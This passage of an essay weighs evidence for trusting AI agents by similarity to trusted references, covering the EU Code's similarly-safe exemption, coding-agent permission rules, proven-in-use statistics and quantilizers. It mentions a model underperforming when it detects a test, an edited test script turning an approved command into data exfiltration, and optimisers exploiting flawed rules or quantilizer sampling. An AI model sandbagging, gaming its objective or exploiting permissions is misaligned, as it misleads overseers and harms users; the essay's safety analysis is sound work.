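The same commenter objects that conservatism would put an AI at a significant disadvantage against one without the restriction. The commenter would prefer the AI to consider many hypotheses about what a burrito is and make the thing most likely to be one. Someone replies on the page that this could still produce something extreme. If the examples contrast fresh burritos with stale ones, the AI might make something so unlike a stale burrito that no one would want to eat it. It might also find a strange object whose appearance convinces its judges that it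 is a burrito. The commenter thinks the dispute is largely empirical, but the respondent worries that tests on simple systems might not settle it before the stakes became high.

Arbital gives a more serious warning about its own proposal. Even a simple and conservative concept may include a few dangerous cases, and a powerful search for the best plan may find them. The engineering cases differ in this respect, since nothing about Ladkin's temperature sensor made it likely to end up in the one plant where the assessor's comparison failed. A planner that discards unfamiliar options and picks the highest-scoring one left will tend to choose a plan that the definition of "familiar" wrongly includes, if such plans score well.

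Arbital suggests two remedies. One is to send unfamiliar steps to the user, which brings back the usual weaknesses of human checking. The other is to treat a familiar-looking plan as unfamiliar if no other familiar-looking plan has some special property that the search was seeking. Arbital concedes that this may be hard to define, because every plan is special in the sense that the AI chose it. Later theoretical work replaces "familiar" with a measured distance from a trusted policy, so the warning can be studied mathematically.

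### Models: Appendix 2 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Providers can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is dated 10 July 2025 and mentions no revised version. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The underlying rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

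Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, let a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control, so a model can qualify for one risk and not for another. The reference must meet three conditions:

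1. It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The provider can see enough of its characteristics, including its capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

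1. After identifying the risks, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the models, for instance in tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

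Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the provider must allow a sufficiently wide safety margin.

The benchmark condition only limits how high a model can score, so a much weaker model passes easily. That makes sense for risks that generally grow with capability, such as helping someone build a weapon. It makes less sense for mistakes and manipulation by outsiders, since a weaker model may be easier to trick. The third condition covers that possibility, but only if the provider knows of the difference. Low scores also count towards the exemption, so a model that underperformed when it detected a test would look safer than it was. The Code requires providers to run the benchmarks under its general evaluation rules, which call for methods that minimise this problem.

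For the risk concerned, a model with this status needs no evaluation by independent outside experts before release. The provider also doesn't have to give such experts free access to it afterwards. If the status covers every systemic risk the provider identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly report updates that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models. It does not have to publish a summary of the model's safety report, and if all its models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its safety framework either. It must still identify the risks, monitor the model, report serious incidents, and send the AI Office a report justifying the comparison.

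These savings could be considerable. The experts who led the drafting wrote in the opening statement of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. But the Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Qualified evaluators are scarce enough that the Code has rules for providers that search for one and can't find one. The Code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Exempting near-copies would give evaluators more time for models that are really new.

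### How the Code differs from the 510(k) test

Both systems accept references that never passed the test now in force. A model on sale on 9 July 2025 can serve as a reference under the Code, much as a device that predates the modern US device law can serve as a predicate. Neither system requires a minimum record of use. Unlike the 510(k) test, the Code excludes a reference that the provider has reasonable grounds to consider unsafe. The EU rail regulation is stricter than either because it accepts only reference systems that would still pass today.

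The visibility condition resembles the EU's data-access rule for medical devices. The Code presumes that a provider has enough visibility if it developed the reference model itself or has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. Few companies give competitors that much access, so most comparisons will probably be between models from the same developer.

The Code also appears to prevent predicate creep, though not explicitly. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. Applied to Appendix 2, the same method suggests that a model accepted only by comparison does not become a reference. A reference released after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment. If a reference loses its status, the provider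 may have to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment for the model compared with it, which implies that this model had not completed the full assessment. A chain of comparisons, each allowing a minor increase in capability, would also defeat the purpose of keeping risks acceptable.

This is one reading of the text, and a provider could argue for another. The exemption from outside evaluation is in the appendix that specifies which evaluations a full assessment needs, so the provider could argue that a model using the exemption has still completed a full assessment and can serve as a reference. The AI Office could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance. On the first reading, each comparison goes back to a fully assessed model or one from before the Code, so small differences cannot build up from one exempt model to the next.

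If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference or apply the Code in full to the model that depended on it. Devices cleared under 510(k) have no such deadline when a predicate fails. Six months is still a long time, since the developer may have replaced the model by then. A second safeguard in the Code may work sooner. The Code defines "similar model" to include both reference models and models accepted by comparison with them. If a serious incident or near miss involving one gives the provider reason to doubt its safety case for the other, the provider must repeat the risk assessment and update the report within a reasonable time.

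Outsiders would struggle to check how well this works. A provider sends its justification for a comparison to the AI Office, and the exemption can remove the duty to publish a summary. A provider could therefore use Appendix 2 without its customers or independent researchers finding out. The FDA, by contrast, publishes a database of 510(k) clearances and usually a summary that names the predicate, so researchers can trace chains of devices and compare them with recalls.

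### When developers test a model again

Developers' policies have used a simpler similarity measure, often based on "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in method. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute on tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

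Anthropic relied on this rule in August 2025. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.1 states that the model met neither criterion relative to Claude Opus 4, so the policy did not require new evaluations for catastrophic risks. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to follow the model's progress and check its assumptions. It therefore used the model's resemblance to an earlier one to decide how much testing was needed, but still did some testing to check that resemblance.

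Anthropic's rule set a fourfold threshold, measured from the last model that had a comprehensive assessment. If two successive models each represent a threefold increase, the second is nine times the tested model and triggers an assessment. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, threefold steps would never trigger one, and the models could move any distance from the last one tested.

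Developers often revise these policies, and numerical thresholds can be dropped when they do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a policy based mainly on the EU Code might look. The hypothetical developer runs lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each training phase beyond the initial one, and before giving the model new tools or new teams access to it. It conducts a full assessment before release and repeats it every six months for its most capable models, subject to the Code's exemption for similarly safe models. METR does not present the template as a recommendation or as enough to make the risks acceptable. The template's triggers still improve on compute alone, because a model that gains access to a payment system can do a new kind of damage without any change in its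 effective compute.

### Actions: from one approval to a pattern

Coding agents read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, many ask for approval before taking an action that could change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets the user approve a command once, reject it, or approve it and not be asked again. The last choice creates a permission rule, a stored instruction that lets the agent take every action matching a pattern.

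Anthropic's documentation describes rules that allow an action, require the user's approval or block it. Blocking rules override the others. A rule can name one exact command or cover every command that begins with certain words, so a programmer who has watched the agent run one test can allow all commands starting with "npm run test". Choosing "Don't ask again" for file edits lasts only for the session, but for shell commands it carries over to later sessions in that project. Teams can also share a file of rules, so a new colleague starts with approvals for actions they have never seen.

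In OpenAI's Codex, rules likewise match the opening words of a command, and the strictest matching rule takes precedence. Whoever writes a rule can attach examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex checks the rule against them. These examples are like the positive and negative cases in the number game, except that a person draws the boundary. Codex can also suggest a rule when it requests approval, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully. A hurried user may accept a broader rule than the one command on the screen justifies.

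In each case, the approved command is the reference and the pattern is the similarity measure. The software compares only the text of the commands. "npm run test" runs whatever the project's configuration file lists under "test". If the agent or a colleague edits that file, the same command can delete data or send it elsewhere, and the permission rule still matches. The rule has no equivalent of the change analysis in ISO 26262, under which a modified component must be examined again.

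Anthropic also warns that a text pattern meant to limit a download command to one website is fragile, because the command's options can appear in another order, or the command can use a different protocol or follow a redirect to another site. However, Claude Code recognises the symbols that join commands, so permission to run a test does not extend to a deletion command added after it.

Permission rules require less evidence than any of the regimes for machines and devices. One approval is enough, the person whose time the rule saves makes the decision, and the rule can stay in force until someone removes it. That may be reasonable for reading a file or running a test, where the harm is small and people prompted every few seconds would learn to click without reading.

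Both companies also offer sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections that a command can reach. A sandbox limits the effect of an action whether or not the action looks familiar. If the altered test script runs in a sandbox with no network access, it can still damage the project's files, but it can't send them to an outsider.

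## How much a record without failures proves

A coding agent's permission rule can rest on a single approval, whereas a SIL 2 claim for continuous use requires 30 million hours of operation without a failure. The same short calculation shows how much each record proves.

### From a clean record to a limit

Suppose an item fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, meaning that one outcome has no bearing on the next. The probability of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An assessor who has seen such a record wants to know how large p could still be. By convention, the assessor rules out any p that would have given a record this clean less than a 5% chance, so the limit is the p that solves

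(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 99%, the assessor puts 0.01 in place of 0.05, and the limit becomes 4.6/n.

After 10,000 approved refunds without a failure, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. The real rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record cannot show that. The shop's 4,000 refunds give a limit of about 7.5 in 10,000. The shortcut does not work for a single approval, where the exact equation gives a limit of 95%, so one good result cannot rule out a command that fails 19 times in 20.

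Showing that a system meets a target of one failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A single unit would have to run for more than 340,000 years.

Annex D in part 7 of IEC 61508 applies this arithmetic to existing software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) reduce the figures to a rule in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. To show a failure rate below 10^−x per hour, a supplier needs 3 × 10^x hours without a failure for 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10^x for 99%. The same multipliers apply when counting separate demands, such as refund requests, instead of hours. Ladkin and Littlewood's tables use the most lenient rate in each SIL, so they give 3 million hours for SIL 2, while Analog Devices calculates 30 million.

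| Target failure rate | Clean uses or hours, 95% | Clean uses or hours, 99% | Time at 4,000 refunds a year, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 9 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 750 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 75,000 years |

A modest claim therefore needs relatively few uses without a failure to support it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that accepts a customer-support model only if the 95% limit on serious failures is below 2.5% of billing conversations. By the exact formula, 119 conversations without a serious failure would be enough. If there is a failure, the claim can still be supported, but it takes more uses, because one failure in n uses raises the limit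 from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

A clean record is also much stronger evidence that the next few uses will be clean than that a long run of them will be. If the assessor begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the probability that the next m uses will all be clean, after n clean ones, is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean refunds, the next 100 have a 99% chance of all being clean, and the next 10,000 have only about a 50% chance. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe "confidence bootstrapping", a scheme by Bishop and colleagues that makes use of this difference. The developer releases a self-driving car in stages, and clean operation in one stage supports a cautious prediction about the next.

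### What the arithmetic takes for granted

Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance because they found Annex D sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had also told Ladkin of developers who wanted to "put in the numbers" from a log and read off a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood warn that this generally fails because the conditions behind the formula do not hold. The future operational profile must match the recorded one, each use must be independent of the others, someone must have noticed every failure, and the item must not have changed.

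They insist that the first condition requires an identical profile, not just a similar one. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. The supplier's records leave out maintenance sessions as irrelevant. If a customer's plant occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will fail there, even though the two patterns of use match in every other way. The profile also includes conditions that nobody has listed. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning signals in any way. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

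The mathematics requires only that past and future inputs come from the same distribution. The inputs themselves need not recur, just as a pollster need not interview the same people twice to learn about a population. Ladkin and Littlewood overstate this requirement when they discuss operating systems. They treat everything between start-up and shutdown as one long input, observe that such an input almost never occurs twice, and conclude that the future would have to repeat exactly the inputs in the log. By that standard, no record of conversations with a language model could count as evidence, since customers do not repeat whole conversations word for word. Even under the weaker requirement, it is hard to show that the distribution has stayed the same when the log covers a tiny part of it.

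Uses of an item are not independent if it carries something over from one use to the next. Bernd Sieker, an engineer whom Ladkin and Littlewood cite, pointed out that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, as a source of random numbers, so each run begins with remnants of the last. A program's memory does not affect the calculation if the program returns to a known state between uses, as many reactor protection systems do. A refund agent comes close to this if it starts every conversation afresh, but not if it keeps notes on customers or reads its own earlier decisions for guidance.

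Uses can also depend on one another because they share a cause. Suppose the shop's 10,000 refunds came in 500 batches, each caused by one delayed delivery van, and the agent decided every case in a batch the same way. The record then contains only 500 independent trials, and the limit is 6 in 1,000, twenty times the earlier limit. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when an assessor doubts that runs are independent, further runs without failures can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. A system whose failures come in clusters would also produce a long run of successes before the first cluster.

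The condition that someone notices every failure is easier to put into numbers. If staff notice only a share d of the failures, the clean log puts an upper limit on d · p, so the limit on p becomes 3/(d · n). With 10,000 refunds, that limit is 6 in 10,000 if staff notice half the failures and 3 in 1,000 if they notice a tenth. The share noticed is likely to be lowest for the failures that matter most. King, in the mailing-list thread *RE : Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, suggested that operating records may contain more evidence of equipment failing safely than of it failing dangerously. At the refund desk, customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund but are unlikely to report one they were not owed.

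A log can also record failures without recording their kind. Salako and Muhammad consider a self-driving car's monitor that makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed hazards. If the log records only the total, an assessor can't rule out that all four were missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such records can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the records cautiously.

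It can be hard to decide what counts as a failure of a language model. Zhao describes experiments by Zhou and colleagues on several families of models, in which the versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. Human judges overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. An improved model could therefore have fewer recorded failures partly because its mistakes are harder to see.

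### When the mix of work changes

An agent can keep a clean record and still be about to fail often, with no change to the agent at all. Suppose that 99.9% of its actions are of a common kind that fails once in a million, and 0.1% are of a rare kind that fails once in a hundred. The overall failure rate is

0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Over 10,000 actions the agent would produce 0.11 failures on average, so the record has about a 90% chance of being clean. The assessor then correctly reports that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

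Now the rare kind grows to 10% of actions, perhaps because the shop has started to accept bank transfers. The rate becomes

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

which is about ninety times higher and more than three times the limit that the assessor reported. The next 10,000 actions will produce about ten failures, and the chance of another clean record is about 1 in 22,000.

Anyone who counted the recorded actions by kind could have seen the weakness. Only about ten of the first 10,000 actions were of the rare kind, and ten clean uses leave a 95% upper limit of 26% on its failure rate. If the shop had known that the rare kind was about to reach 10% of actions, it could have calculated a limit of 2.6% for the new mix. To bring the limit for the rare kind down to 1 in 1,000, the shop needs 3,000 clean examples, which would have taken 3 million actions to collect at the old frequency. Testing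 the rare kind on purpose takes far fewer actions, and the results can then be weighted by how often each kind occurs in use. Zhao recommends this technique, which statisticians call importance sampling.

Zhao reports a calculation of this type for a real model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another, so a user who mostly asks questions of the first type has a much more reliable assistant than one who mostly asks the second, though both may think of their work as "reading comprehension". Accuracy can also depend on how the same request is formatted. Zhao cites tests by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Those tests show how much accuracy can vary, but not how often real users would use the formats that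 lower it.

How closely the old and new profiles have to match depends on the target failure rate. If some share of the uses changes and the rest stay the same, the failure rate can rise by at most that share, and only if every changed use fails. A shop that wants fewer than 1 failure in 100, and whose record supports an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, can tolerate a change in half a percent of its cases. A plant that needs fewer than 1 failure in 100 million cannot tolerate an unexamined change in even one case in a million. So Ladkin and Littlewood's demand for an identical profile is reasonable for the highest SILs but excessive for many office tasks.

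Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, also think that IEC 61508 may be too strict in rejecting experience with a slightly different system or setting. They write that small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do. An old record remains relevant after a small change, but it is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become.

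### When a new version takes over

This problem arises most often with a new version, which the supplier usually believes is better than its predecessor but which lacks the predecessor's long record. Bayesian statistics can combine that belief with the record. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results arrive. Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so in 2011 Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues proposed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", and then calculates the answer for the least favourable prior that fits them.

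Prior confidence in a system's safety can greatly reduce the testing needed. By the 3/n rule, a developer needs 300 million miles without a fatal event to show that a self-driving car has no more than one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. Salako and colleagues calculate that about 75 million miles are enough if the developer can justify 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than that.

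Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended the method to replacements by expressing the informal rule "no worse than the existing system" mathematically. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies similar reasoning to a new version of a self-driving car and to the same car in a new place. The calculation that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues made for winter and summer driving is similar, but the vehicle stays the same.

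One of the worked examples from Littlewood and colleagues fits the refund desk. After 10,000 clean refunds, the shop can be 99% confident that its old model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. It now plans to switch to a new model and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse at refunds. With no trials of the new model, the worst-case expected failure rate is

1 − (0.90 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.11

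The 11% comes almost entirely from a 10% chance that the new model is worse and a 1% chance that the old one was not as good as it looked. The least favourable prior assigns all of that probability to a model that fails every time. A single trial without a failure rules that model out. After ten such trials, the worst case is a model that fails in nearly 10% of cases, and the expected failure rate falls to about 0.5%. After a thousand, the expected rate is about 0.1%.

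The old record is most useful early on. An assessor who ignored it and initially treated all failure rates as equally likely would expect a failure rate of about 8% after ten clean trials and would need about 190 to reach 0.5%. The initial confidence also matters less as trials accumulate. If the shop were only 50% confident that the new model is no worse, the same formula would give about 51% before any trials but only about 0.13% after a thousand clean ones. This is a good reason to run some trials even when everyone is sure the update is an improvement.

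In this example, though, the expected rate never falls below 1 in 1,000, however many trials the new model passes. The shop hasn't said how much better than 1 in 1,000 the old model might be, so a conservative calculation assumes it is no better. Littlewood and colleagues found that this lower limit disappears if the assessor can justify some confidence that the old system has no faults at all. With 50% confidence, 10,000 tests without a failure bring the expected rate down to about 4 in 100,000. Such confidence may be defensible for a small program that someone has verified line by line, but it is hard to defend for a language model.

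They also found that a shortcut that looks cautious can be too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is at least as good as the old one might use everything known about the old system as the prior for the new one. In one example, that prior has an average failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the shortcut gives an expected rate of about 9 in a million, while the conservative calculation gives 26 in a million. They differ because the new system could be much better than a poor predecessor and still fail about 36 times in a million, rarely enough for 100,000 tests without a failure to leave some doubt. The conservative calculation assumes such a system wherever the old one might have been poor. The shortcut spreads the same probability over higher failure rates, which tests without a failure quickly rule out.

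A very long record without failures can even reduce confidence in the replacement. In Salako and colleagues' self-driving example, the old version's failure-free miles help most at around 500 million, and beyond that, more of them lower confidence in the new version. The better the old version was, the less the assessor can assume that the new one improves on it, and the assessor's stated beliefs do not rule out a poor successor to an excellent system. The effect comes from worst-case reasoning and would vanish if the assessor had evidence against that combination, but without such evidence, a model with an outstanding record is hard to replace safely.

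All of these calculations depend on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse, and that confidence depends heavily on the kind of change. If the shop keeps its model and adds a separate check that blocks payments to typed-in accounts, almost every mistake the new arrangement makes is one the old arrangement would also have made. Salako and colleagues say that confidence in this type of improvement is usually very high, though an added safety device has occasionally made a system worse. For a repaired bug, Littlewood and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on the history of similar repairs, or using 50% to be cautious.

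Replacing the model offers neither kind of support. A new model with a higher benchmark score is better on average at the benchmark's tasks, but it may still be worse at recognising a fraudulent refund. Zhao notes that Chen and colleagues found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strictest position, requiring testing on the same version of the software as the one in use. It says developers probably cannot transfer data from earlier versions of machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

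In ordinary software, part of a record can sometimes still apply after an update. In Ladkin's hypothetical example, the supplier of a temperature sensor repairs the sensor's logging code and shows that the repair does not interfere with the separate code that processes temperatures. The supplier can then reuse its earlier verification of the temperature code. Some parts of an agent are separate in this way. For example, the record of the program that enforces the $100 limit still applies when the shop changes the model. But the model itself has no known boundary between the part that reads invoices and the part that judges whether a customer is lying.

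You can't tell from the version number alone whether the item has changed. According to Zhao, the item under assessment includes the model's weights, its standing instructions, the settings that control how it picks words, the documents it retrieves, its filters, and the system that routes requests between models. Zhao recommends that a reliability claim include the version and conditions it covers, an expiry date, and a list of the changes that require a new assessment. Zhao also recommends light monitoring between full rounds of testing.

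### The dispute over hours and systematic faults

Some safety engineers reject the whole approach for software. Squair (2013), writing in the same thread as King, described a program with a fatal fault that its surroundings never trigger. It could run for one year or a thousand without trouble, and the fault would still be there. He argued that engineers count hours to measure exposure to random wear, but systematic faults are not random. He therefore saw no reason why a million hours should make such a program "proven in use" if one hour would not.

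Ladkin replied the same day that the statistical approach was a well-rehearsed argument, that it had been universally accepted for decades, and that assessors had applied it successfully to emergency systems in some English nuclear power plants. Leveson, also in the thread, challenged the appeal to acceptance, which is the weaker part of the reply. The stronger part is the reasoning Schäbe and Braband set out, that the program is deterministic but its inputs arrive unpredictably.

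Suppose the inputs to a program trigger a fault once every hundred hours on average. The program has a 99% chance of running for one hour without a failure, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of running for a thousand. So a thousand hours without a failure are strong evidence against a fault of that frequency, and one hour is almost no evidence. Spriggs also defended using statistics for systematic failures, but warned that once engineers have a model, they can easily keep working with the numbers and forget how loosely they may correspond to the real world.

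A clean record supports a claim about how often a program will fail in a given use, not a claim that it has no faults, so the hidden fault in Squair's example is also consistent with the statistics. Zhao recalls a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults appeared, on average, only once in 5,000 years of use. Over fifty years, removing a hundred such faults would prevent one failure, whereas removing a single fault that appears every five years would prevent ten. A program can therefore have many faults and still fail as rarely as its record suggests. But across a million sites, which is closer to the scale of a widely used AI agent, a fault that appears once in 5,000 years at one site would appear about 200 times a year.

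In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Martyn Thomas considered the everyday case in which a company corrects some of the errors users report and the average amount of use between failures goes up. Something about the software has improved, and Thomas would call it reliability. He thought the useful questions were how high a reliability anyone can establish this way and which assumptions they should state first.

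Squair's position was narrower than it first appeared. In a later message that King quotes, Squair explained that one hour and a thousand hours of use carry equal weight if the new environment differs from the old in unknown ways. That is correct, because no amount of past use can establish a limit on the failure rate for inputs that never occurred, as the failure of reused flight software on the Ariane 5 rocket showed. Squair also saw room for some kind of proven-in-use argument. Despite the tone of the thread, both sides by then agreed that hours of use are evidence about the conditions they covered, and that an assessor needs some other argument to go beyond those conditions.

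Leveson's wider objection still holds despite this agreement. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that highly reliable software is not necessarily safe, because it can do exactly what its specification requires and still cause an accident. If the shop instructs the agent to pay whatever account the customer names, a payment to a thief follows the instructions. The log records it as a success, so more payments like it would improve the record.

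Squair's remaining question was whether 300 hours in one environment should count for as much as 100 hours in each of three. Under the formula, the answer depends on where the item will be used next. If it will return to the environment where it ran for 300 hours, those hours count three times as much as 100 hours there. If it may go to any of the three, the varied record is better, because the single-environment record contains no evidence about the other two.

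Hours may also be the wrong unit for measuring a record. Ricque, who worked on industrial safety standards, pointed out that most plant safety systems act only on demand, and that demands are rare because a plant that often needed these systems would be in constant trouble. A shutdown valve can be in service for twenty years and have closed in an emergency only twice. Similarly, a refund agent may have run all year but handled only ten typed-in accounts, so its record for those accounts consists of ten uses.

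## What theory says about agents held close to trusted behaviour

Arbital warns that a search for the best plan may find the few dangerous plans that count as familiar. This applies only to agents that plan, because a passive component such as a valve does not search for anything. A simple calculation shows how much difference searching makes.

Suppose that a rule at the refund desk wrongly accepts one plan in 10,000. If plans arrived at random, a shop with 4,000 refunds a year would wrongly accept one about every two and a half years. Now suppose that the developers trained the agent to maximise customer ratings, and that the wrongly accepted plans earn excellent ratings because they pay people who are owed nothing. An agent that considers 100,000 plans for each case will find about ten of these every time and rank them near the top, so most outcomes will come from the rule's mistakes even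 though its error rate is unchanged.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, treats this problem as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people aim at the measure. Strong optimisation pushes an agent towards unusual options, where the measure no longer tracks the goal, and weaker optimisation may not reveal the problem. A year of good results from a less capable agent is therefore weak evidence about a more capable one under the same rule, even if the customers and their requests stay the same.

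### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

One response is to make the agent search less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with a guarantee, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Taylor's "quantilizer" starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from those, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that a person might take.

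The guarantee takes two lines. Write D(a) for the trusted probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Discarding the lower-ranked actions multiplies the remaining probabilities by at most 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the score leaves out, the expected hidden cost satisfies

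Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

With q = 0.01, the agent's expected hidden harm is at most 100 times that of the people whose actions it draws on. If staff make a disastrous payment once in a million cases, the agent makes one at most once in 10,000. If staff make one in every hundred cases, the limit is 100%, which is no protection, because disastrous payments could fill the top 1% of actions from which the agent chooses.

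This works even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* compares it to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) calculates the benefit in a simple model where an agent can stay in any state, high-reward states are plentiful, and a few states report a false reward. If at most 0.1% of the states report a false reward, an agent that picks at random among the high-reward states falls short of the best possible average reward by at most 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that try to maximise the reward can fall short by nearly 1.

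The random choice has to be among plans that differ in where they lead. If many high-scoring plans lead to the same corrupt state, a random pick among them will probably lead there too. In the comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, someone asks whether a very capable AI could exploit the random choice by producing thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan. The reply is that the AI would choose from samples drawn from a learned model of what trusted people do, so it could not control how many variations the samples contained.

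Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that quantilization gives the best guarantee only when the demonstrators' own actions carry little hidden loss and the score errs mainly by overrating actions. If hidden gains can be unlimited but hidden losses cannot, either plain imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee. If both can be unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. Refunds probably suit a quantilizer, because a refund that looks fine can conceal a large loss but rarely a large gain.

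Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing video pinball. The hopping score rewarded leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. By the designer's real measure, the quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, and did somewhat worse than it at driving and at pinball, which was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

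*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the same extent that it is more powerful. The inequality supports this, because the same factor of 100 limits how much more often the agent can make a disastrous payment and how much more often it can do something brilliant. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, as the agent has to consider about 100 candidates to find one in the top 1%. *When to use quantilization* therefore argues for the method only in jobs where doing somewhat better than a person is enough. The refund desk may be such a job.

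A quantilizer might also hand its work to a program that does maximise. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation would be very rare in the trusted distribution. Delegation may be that rare at a refund desk, but programmers write optimising scripts every day, so a coding agent that imitates them could write one too.

### How ordinary steps make an unusual plan

The factor 1/q applies to a single choice, and most agents make many. If an agent applies the rule separately at each of T steps, the factors multiply, and a sequence of actions can become up to

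(1/q)^T

times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. With q = 0.01 that is 100 for one step, 10,000 for two and a million for three.

Suppose staff change a customer's email address in one case in 100 and, independently, pay a refund by bank transfer in one case in 100, so they do both in one case in 10,000. Each action makes up 1% of what staff do at that point, so a quantilizer that applies q = 0.01 to each action separately could take both every time if they scored highest. Applying q = 0.01 once, to the whole plan, would limit the combination to at most 1% of cases. Predicate creep among medical devices builds up in the same way.

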